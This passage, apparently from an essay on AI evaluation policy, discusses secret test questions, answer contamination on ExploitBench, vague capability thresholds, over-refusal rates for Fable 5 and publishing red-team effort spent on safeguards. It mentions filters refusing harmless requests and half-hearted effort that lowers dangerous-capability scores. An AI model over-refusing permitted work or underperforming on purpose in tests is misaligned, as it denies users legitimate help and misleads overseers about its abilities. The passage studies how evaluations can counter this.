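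This suits refusal tests well. A developer who doesn't know which harmful and harmless requests an evaluator will use has good reason to handle both properly. Undisclosed questions also reduce the chance that a model has seen the answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers, so it built an internal version from 20 more recent flaws. That version was new to the model, but OpenAI knew what was in it because it had written the test itself.

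Keeping the questions secret helps much less with capability thresholds, because a half-hearted effort lowers the score whatever the questions are. A secret or vague threshold may make matters worse. In Ederer, Holden and Meyer's model, the agent doesn't know the rule, but when an AI company sets a vague threshold for itself, it is outsiders who don't know, and the company can decide after seeing the result whether it crosses the threshold.

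Evaluators can also score the quality that the pass mark leaves out. Vals AI published two sets of results for Fable 5, one that included the substitute model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Comparing them shows how much usefulness the filters remove and how much the substitute restores. A maximum over-refusal rate would be another pass mark and, like GIA's Excellent grade, would leave room for quality to vary among those that pass. Publishing the rate itself gives a developer credit for every improvement. The test has to cover the system that customers use, including its classifiers.

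Pass marks for dangerous abilities do not measure how much effort went into finding those abilities. Anthropic already publishes some effort figures for attacks on its safeguards. One outside company spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Developers could also report the hours, computing power, model versions and result of each run for every capability test. A low score after weeks of serious attempts is much more reassuring than the same score after an afternoon, and a company that had to publish its effort alongside its score would gain less by stopping early.
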